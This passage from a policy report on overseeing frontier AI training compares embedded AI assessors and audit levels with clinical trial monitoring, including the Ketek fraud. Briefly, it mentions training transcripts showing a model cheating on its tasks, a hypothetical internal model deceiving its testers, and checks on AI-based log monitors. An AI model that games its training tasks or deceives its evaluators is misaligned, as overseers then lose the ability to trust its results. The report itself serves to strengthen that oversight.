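| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company supplies about a particular system | A score that does not hold up when repeated, or a conclusion the company's evidence does not support | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a view of the company as a whole | A safeguard that exists only on paper, or a risk from internal use that tests of one product would miss | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
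| AAL-3 | The full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | A false claim that matches the company's own records | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception that would change the conclusions | An organised attempt to mislead the auditor | Not yet feasible |

The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are partly technical. To rule out deception, an auditor would need evidence the company could not have forged, such as readings from secure meters on chips, results from re-running segments of the training, and chip totals from suppliers. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make such audits possible.

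Nobody has officially graded the current arrangements. The last column below is a judgement based on their published terms.

| Arrangement | View of training | Limits on publication | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI testing | Sometimes early checkpoints, chosen by the developer | No provision for public results in CAISI's agreements; AISI publishes some | AAL-1 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A model near release, or earlier if the developer asks | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework | AAL-1 at most |
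| METR at Anthropic | Internal research data; the pledge also covers training pipelines | Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did | Approaching AAL-2 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Models during training, within agreed limits | Public reports that can describe the limits | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts from past runs, and tests used in post-training | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | AAL-1 |

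METR's work at Anthropic ranks highest because METR examined the company's research as a whole and used extensive non-public data. Apollo's pilot was designed to be similarly broad, but its grade depends on how much access OpenAI ultimately allows. Transluce sees unusual material on a single subject, and OpenAI selected much of it.

Some of these arrangements make training visible, but not in the form that licensing would require. The published terms concern how models behave and how companies test them. Transluce's terms, the most detailed, give no right to see chip logs, the training data or the full series of checkpoints. Transcripts from a training run can show an assessor that the model was cheating on its tasks, but not how much compute the run used or whether the company was running another one elsewhere.

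Being in the building helps assessors a little in finding undeclared work, because employees may mention it, and OpenAI's rules provide for conversations with them. But a company hiding a project would presumably hide it from most of its staff too, so an assessor with access like an ordinary employee's might not find it.

### How much six people can check

Anthropic and OpenAI each have thousands of machines producing records, while each publicly known embedded team has a handful of people. When Anthropic searched its logs for hacking incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had picked out. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 42 years to read them all. Any embedded team will therefore rely heavily on software, probably including AI models, to decide what to read. If those models come from the company under assessment, the team needs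 to check them too, for example by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the models find.

Governments would find it hard to copy the arrangement at scale. A 36-person unit, the size of the European Commission's, could place six people at each of six companies but would have nobody left for other work. Hiring more is difficult because AI companies want the same specialists. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

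Brundage and colleagues would have the available auditors choose their methods by how fast the subject changes. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automatic monitoring. Each finding would expire once its assumptions no longer held. Assessors who spend six weeks at OpenAI cannot work this way, though a permanent team at Anthropic might.

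### Independence

Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. METR also reports that AI companies have given it free model access and usage credits (METR).

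METR's record is evidence against part of this. It found publicly that one Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion, and disagreed with another about whether the company had crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that was afraid of Anthropic would probably have done neither. But Gyges's other objection stands, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The comparison with banking would hold only if evaluators had a legal right to access, as licensed verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act.

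Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted some safeguards against conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI requires assessors to disclose conflicts. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI can still reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Security and confidentiality are reasonable concerns for a company with valuable secrets, but the veto could also keep out a particularly persistent investigator. A licensing authority could keep the security check and give the final decision to someone other than the company.

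Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and ways to pay for audits other than a fee from the audited company. Several contributors belong to organisations that would gain work if audits became common. They include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, and the lead author works at AVERI, a nonprofit devoted to AI auditing. This is no reason to reject the levels, but a regulator should not let auditors grade their own work.

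### What companies hold back, and from whom

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". OpenAI's agreement with Transluce similarly allows redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

These reasons are somewhat persuasive. If a report explained how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, other developers could copy the method, and the whole industry might advance faster than its safeguards. But a licensing inspector would need information about compute and training. The difference in topic probably explains why much more was redacted from METR's report on research acceleration than from its wide-ranging report in the spring, which had few redactions.

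Giving evaluators the right to disclose that a redaction mattered is a useful compromise. Readers learn which conclusions they cannot check, and redaction becomes slightly embarrassing for the company, but readers who need the evidence still do not have it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

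OpenAI's pilot follows half of that suggestion. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The published terms do not provide for sending the report to any government, and they forbid Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If the pilot's internal model turned out to deceive its testers, the committee would learn of it from the report, but the public version could not mention it.

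## What clinical trial monitoring offers as a model

Embedded assessors have worked inside AI companies only since the autumn of 2026. Drug regulators have spent decades supervising experiments in progress, and medical researchers have run randomised trials to find out how much checking is worth paying for. A licensing authority for AI could borrow some of their methods, but a training run differs from a drug trial in ways that make several of them less effective.

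### Oversight of a drug trial

In the United States, the company or institution responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to people. The application includes results from animal tests, details of how the sponsor makes the drug, and the trial's protocol. The protocol fixes in advance who may take part, what treatment they get and which outcome will be used to judge whether the drug works.

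The FDA has 30 days to object to a trial. If it does not, the trial can start once an ethics committee has approved it. Under Salvador's proposal, training could not start until the regulator approved it. The 30-day rule protects sponsors from a slow regulator, but it also lets a trial start when an overworked agency has not read the application in time. A new AI authority with few staff would often run that risk under the same rule.

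Staff at each hospital or clinic in a trial (a site) record what happens to a patient in the patient's file, then copy the relevant figures into a form for the sponsor. The sponsor's monitors visit the site and compare the two, a check called source data verification. If the file gives a blood pressure of 142 and the form gives 124, the monitor asks the site to correct the form. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* distinguishes these checks from centralised monitoring, in which staff analyse the incoming data remotely for unusual patterns.

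Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. At planned intervals during the trial, the committee compares the treatment groups' results, which the sponsor usually does not see. It then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. FDA guidance recommends such a committee mainly for trials in which deaths or serious illness are at stake.

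According to *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research* (Feehan and Garcia-Diaz, 2020), the FDA may also inspect a site itself, with or without notice, including during a trial, and may copy and verify its records. The doctor in charge of a site must keep those records for at least two years after the FDA approves the drug for the use under study. No AI law described earlier explicitly requires developers to keep checkpoints and data batches in this way.

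Inspectors visit only a few of a trial's sites. In a trial of the cancer drug cediranib, they visited 4 of 62, according to *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*. They found that poor oversight by the sponsor had led to uneven conduct and reporting. Four visits can reveal a fault that affects the whole trial, but if a single site had been fraudulent, a random sample of four would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including it.

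The current international standard for clinical trial monitoring is E6(R3), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies. ICH published it on 6 January 2025, and it took effect in the European Union that July (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*). The FDA published it in September, but FDA guidance is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*).

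Under E6(R3), sponsors should match their checks to the risks. AMWA NorCal's *Beyond Compliance* explains that sponsors must still use source records to verify the data most critical to a trial's quality. Checking every figure used to be common, and several studies have tested whether it was worth the effort.

### How much checking is worthwhile

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) is the largest analysis of source data verification, covering 1,168 completed studies by 53 sponsors. It was done for TransCelerate, a nonprofit that works with drug companies. After sites had entered their data, 3.7 per cent of it changed for any reason. In the median study, source data verification led to changes in 1.1 per cent of the data. Visits built around this check can cost up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

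Visits may be better at finding omissions. In the median study, sites entered 11.8 per cent of all side effects and other medical problems within a week after a monitor checked the patient's data, which suggests that the visits prompted many of those entries. Sites would have made some of them anyway, for example when a laboratory returned results late.

Sheetz and colleagues also looked at 1,376 serious faults that drug companies' own auditors found. Only 11 per cent concerned whether forms matched the files. Another 39 per cent concerned the quality of the files and whether the site followed the protocol.

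The authors worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and for Medidata, which sells trial software, so their employers stood to gain from fewer visits. Their analysis also cannot show how careless sites would become if they knew nobody would check. Three large randomised comparisons provide better evidence on that point.

ADAMON, a German study, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every figure for every patient. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but in most cases checked other key data for only 20 to 50 per cent of patients. Independent auditors, who did not know which type of monitoring each site had received, then examined the files of 1,618 patients.

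*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports that auditors found at least one major violation for 64.2 per cent of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2 per cent at sites with risk-adapted monitoring. Monitors had spent 2.7 times as long at the extensively monitored sites, but after adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the share of patients with a major violation was almost the same in both groups. The extra monitoring could have lowered that share by at most 8.2 percentage points.

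Neither method seemed to prevent mistakes, since patients who joined a site later had no fewer violations than those who joined earlier. Monitoring did help to correct mistakes, as auditors no longer found 69 per cent of the consent problems that monitors had reported. Extensive monitoring may also have uncovered more missing reports. Of the serious medical events that sites had failed to report on time, 18 per cent were still unreported at the audit under extensive monitoring, compared with 31 per cent under risk-adapted monitoring.

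ADAMON does not show that light inspection is enough for a frontier training run, because the study excluded high-risk trials. Its risk-adapted plan for those trials was nearly as demanding as full monitoring. A regulator that considered a run dangerous enough to license would presumably classify it as high-risk too.

OPTIMON, a French study, made a similar comparison in 22 research projects of low to intermediate risk. It assigned 83 sites to full checking or to monitoring based on the project's risk, and analysed 759 participants from 68 of them. The outcome was the share of participants with no major fault remaining in their consent, eligibility, main result or reports of serious events. Combining OPTIMON with ADAMON gives a risk ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference, but the plausible range is 0.81 to 1.33. Klatte's systematic review of eight monitoring studies found with moderate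 certainty that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive monitoring, which took three to five times the resources.

The third comparison was part of START, an international HIV trial with 4,371 participants at 196 sites. Every site had central monitoring and checked its own records twice a year, and about half also received a yearly visit. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) found major problems for 6.4 per cent of participants at the visited sites and 3.8 per cent at the others. Unlike ADAMON, START had no separate audit, so the higher figure means the visits uncovered more problems. Some problems at the other sites probably went unnoticed.

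The 469 visits cost over $2 million. Assuming the visited sites would otherwise have had the same rate as the others, the visits uncovered about 55 extra participants with a problem, at more than $36,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged that the visits had limited value for the trial. Klatte adds that none of the problems missed without visits seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

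START found no fraud in either group, so it shows how well visits uncover ordinary mistakes but provides little evidence about whether they would expose a site that was lying.

### The Ketek fraud

Study 3014 was a large safety study of Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis (later Sanofi-Aventis). The FDA's advisers had asked for it in 2001 because they were worried about liver damage. Aventis paid doctors $400 for each patient they enrolled. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, reported 407 patients in about five months, which would have earned her roughly $163,000.

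FDA staff inspected her site in October 2002 and referred the case to the agency's criminal investigators. In a notice to Kirkman-Campbell, the FDA (2007) said the investigators had gathered evidence that more than 200 of the patients had never taken part and that one did not exist. She had also falsified documents to make the invented patient seem real. She pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

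Routine monitoring had picked up the signs. Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored the site for a contractor, told Congress that another site in the town had enrolled only 12 patients, while Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled 30 or more in a day and some when the office was closed. She said every consent form had a discrepancy and one was a blatant forgery. Her testimony is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug Supply* (2007).

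The enrolment figures alone should have raised suspicion. Not one of the 407 patients had withdrawn or lost contact. If only 2 per cent of patients normally did so, the chance of losing none would be 0.98^407, or about 1 in 3,700. Someone could have spotted this without visiting Alabama.

Cisneros emailed her findings to her employer and to Aventis, and called the ethics board, whose president preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. She testified that Aventis knew of the fraud. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reports that the company said it learned of the fraud only after submitting the study, through criminal investigators with "tools at their disposal that may not be available to study sponsors". In a warning letter that October, the FDA (2007) concluded that Aventis had failed to make the study's doctors follow the protocol and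 the law.

The FDA also handled the evidence badly. David Ross, who had led its safety review of Ketek, testified that FDA managers hid the fraud from the agency's advisers, who voted for approval in January 2003. Neither Aventis nor the managers testified at that hearing. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 and later said it had not relied on the study, but Ross disputed this. Feehan and Garcia-Diaz report that doctors later linked the drug to severe liver injury in dozens of patients, four of whom died.

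For a training licence, the most useful lesson is about who receives a monitor's report. Cisneros reported to companies with an interest in finishing the study and to a board that the sponsor paid. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make a warning like hers harder to suppress. The advisers' experience suggests that the public or an outside panel should also learn when evidence is in doubt.

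### From the clinic to the cluster

Most of the devices used in drug trials have a counterpart in a training run.

| Drug trial | Training run | What the check would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Training plan filed before the run | Whether the developer changed the model, data or compute after starting |
| Patient files | Scheduler logs, data batches and full test transcripts | Whether the reported compute, data and scores match the originals |
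| Centralised monitoring | Power readings, loss curves and chip totals | Which jobs or stages need a closer look |
| Interim analysis | Checkpoint review by an independent board | Whether to continue, add safeguards or pause |
| Inspection | Visit to the cluster without notice | Whether the machines, staff and records are as the developer described them |

ADAMON's sampling plan would transfer well. An inspector could confirm a few essential facts about every job, such as which chips it used and whether its hashes form an unbroken chain, and check the remaining details for a sample of jobs. At sites in medium-risk trials, ADAMON's monitors also checked every figure for one randomly chosen patient to find systematic mistakes. An inspector could similarly trace one small fine-tuning job from the raw data to the final score.

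Many of the violations in the study came from protocols that were needlessly complicated or too specific, and a training plan could have the same problem. Engineers restart runs and adjust settings all the time, and a plan that fixed every setting would produce so many trivial breaches that inspectors might overlook a serious one. A better plan would list the few changes that need advance approval and let the developer log the rest.

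Engineers need to see how their model is doing to train it, so a checkpoint board could not copy the secrecy of a data monitoring committee. But it could keep the results of its own private tests from the developer and announce only whether the run may continue, which would make it harder to train the model to pass those tests. The board would also need more power than a data monitoring committee, whose recommendations the trial's sponsor can reject.

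### Five looks at the same run

Checking a trial's results repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a trial tests a drug that does nothing, and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect by luck. If the committee analyses the accumulated data five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stops at the first "significant" result, the chance of stopping by mistake rises to about 14 per cent. It would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5) if each analysis used a separate set of data, but it is lower here because each analysis includes the data from the previous ones.

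If inspectors add up a model's failures over all the training checkpoints so far, the 14 per cent figure is a reasonable guide to the chance of a false alarm during the run. If they judge each checkpoint only on a fresh test, the chance is closer to 23 per cent. Either way, a regulator that wants to keep that chance to 5 per cent or less must require stronger evidence at each checkpoint before raising an alarm.

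Trials commonly use one of two sets of limits, named after the statisticians who devised them. The percentages show how unlikely a result must be, if nothing is wrong, before the committee stops the trial.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| False alarm at any look | 5% | 5% |

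Suppose a developer forecasts that the first checkpoint will answer half of 500 test questions correctly. By chance, the score would typically vary by about 2.2 percentage points. With an uncorrected 5 per cent limit, a score 4.4 points above the forecast would stop the run. The gap would have to reach 5.4 points under Pocock's limit and about 10 under O'Brien and Fleming's.

O'Brien and Fleming's limits suit a sponsor that hopes to prove a drug works, because they discourage stopping on weak early evidence and leave the final analysis almost unchanged. They are less suited to looking for danger. An unexpected jump at the first checkpoint is a valuable warning because most of the training is still to come, and a regulator would not want to ignore a jump of nine points. Trial committees, too, often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for success.

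A false alarm also costs less in training, because a developer can resume a paused run. At the earlier figure of $2.4 million a day for idle chips, a week's pause would cost $16.8 million. A 14 per cent chance of one mistaken pause would cost $2.4 million on average, less than 2 per cent of the chip cost for the 56-day run. A regulator could reasonably accept more than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, as long as it chose the figure before training began.

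It could also avoid most false alarms by testing twice. A result beyond the ordinary 5 per cent limit would trigger a second test with new questions, and only a second failure would pause the run. If the two tests were independent, the chance of a false pause would be 0.25 per cent at each look and about 1.2 per cent over five looks. But real problems would also have to show up twice. If each test caught a given problem 80 per cent of the time, the pair would catch it 64 per cent of the time.

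These limits allow only for chance variation in the scores, so the tolerance range in the licence has to allow for a bad forecast or a broken test.

### Where a training run differs from a trial

In a clinical trial, an inspector can check the sponsor's files against outside sources, by asking patients whether they took part and by consulting records that hospitals keep for their own purposes. In a training run, the developer often writes both the logs and the report based on them. Comparing the two would catch copying errors and careless work, but a developer that falsified both could pass, just as a forged patient file can match a forged form. The closest equivalents to hospital records are a cloud provider's bills, readings from the regulator's own power meter, and hashes that the regulator received during the run.

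A trial also has many sites, so an unusual one stands out. Kirkman-Campbell's 407 patients looked suspicious partly because a site in the same town had 12. A frontier run may use a single site, and few other companies train anything similar. Inspectors could compare one stretch of the run with another, but that would not reveal a fault present from the start.

Trials have an agreed endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the treatment worked. Several of the ADAMON trials used survival, which is easy to define and check. AI researchers have no comparable measure of whether a model is safe to keep training. They have many tests, but some become too easy for models within months, so a checkpoint board would have to replace some of its endpoints while the licence is in force. Changing a drug trial's endpoint after seeing results is a well-known way to get a misleading answer, so the board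 should choose each new test before it sees how the model performs on it.

Training is also much faster than most drug development. A 30-day review would take more than half as long as the 56-day example run, and a committee that met every three months might not meet before the run ended. The FDA inspected Kirkman-Campbell's site about seven months after she submitted her last patient forms. If an inspection came that long after a training run, the model could have been in use for most of that time, and the developer might have trained its successor.

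When a clinical trial stops, the sponsor can stop supplying the drug, and participants would need another source for any further doses. But when a training run is paused, staff can still copy and use the working checkpoint it has produced. An order to stop training would therefore do little to reduce the existing model's risks unless it also covered the use of every saved copy.

Under drug law, doctors may generally give an unapproved drug only under a protocol or a special exemption. A training licence could similarly let a developer use an unfinished model only for purposes listed in its plan, such as safety tests, and require permission for anything else. Inspectors would have to check compliance against the access logs of the servers that hold the checkpoints. The developer usually controls these logs, and they would not show what someone did with a copy on another machine.
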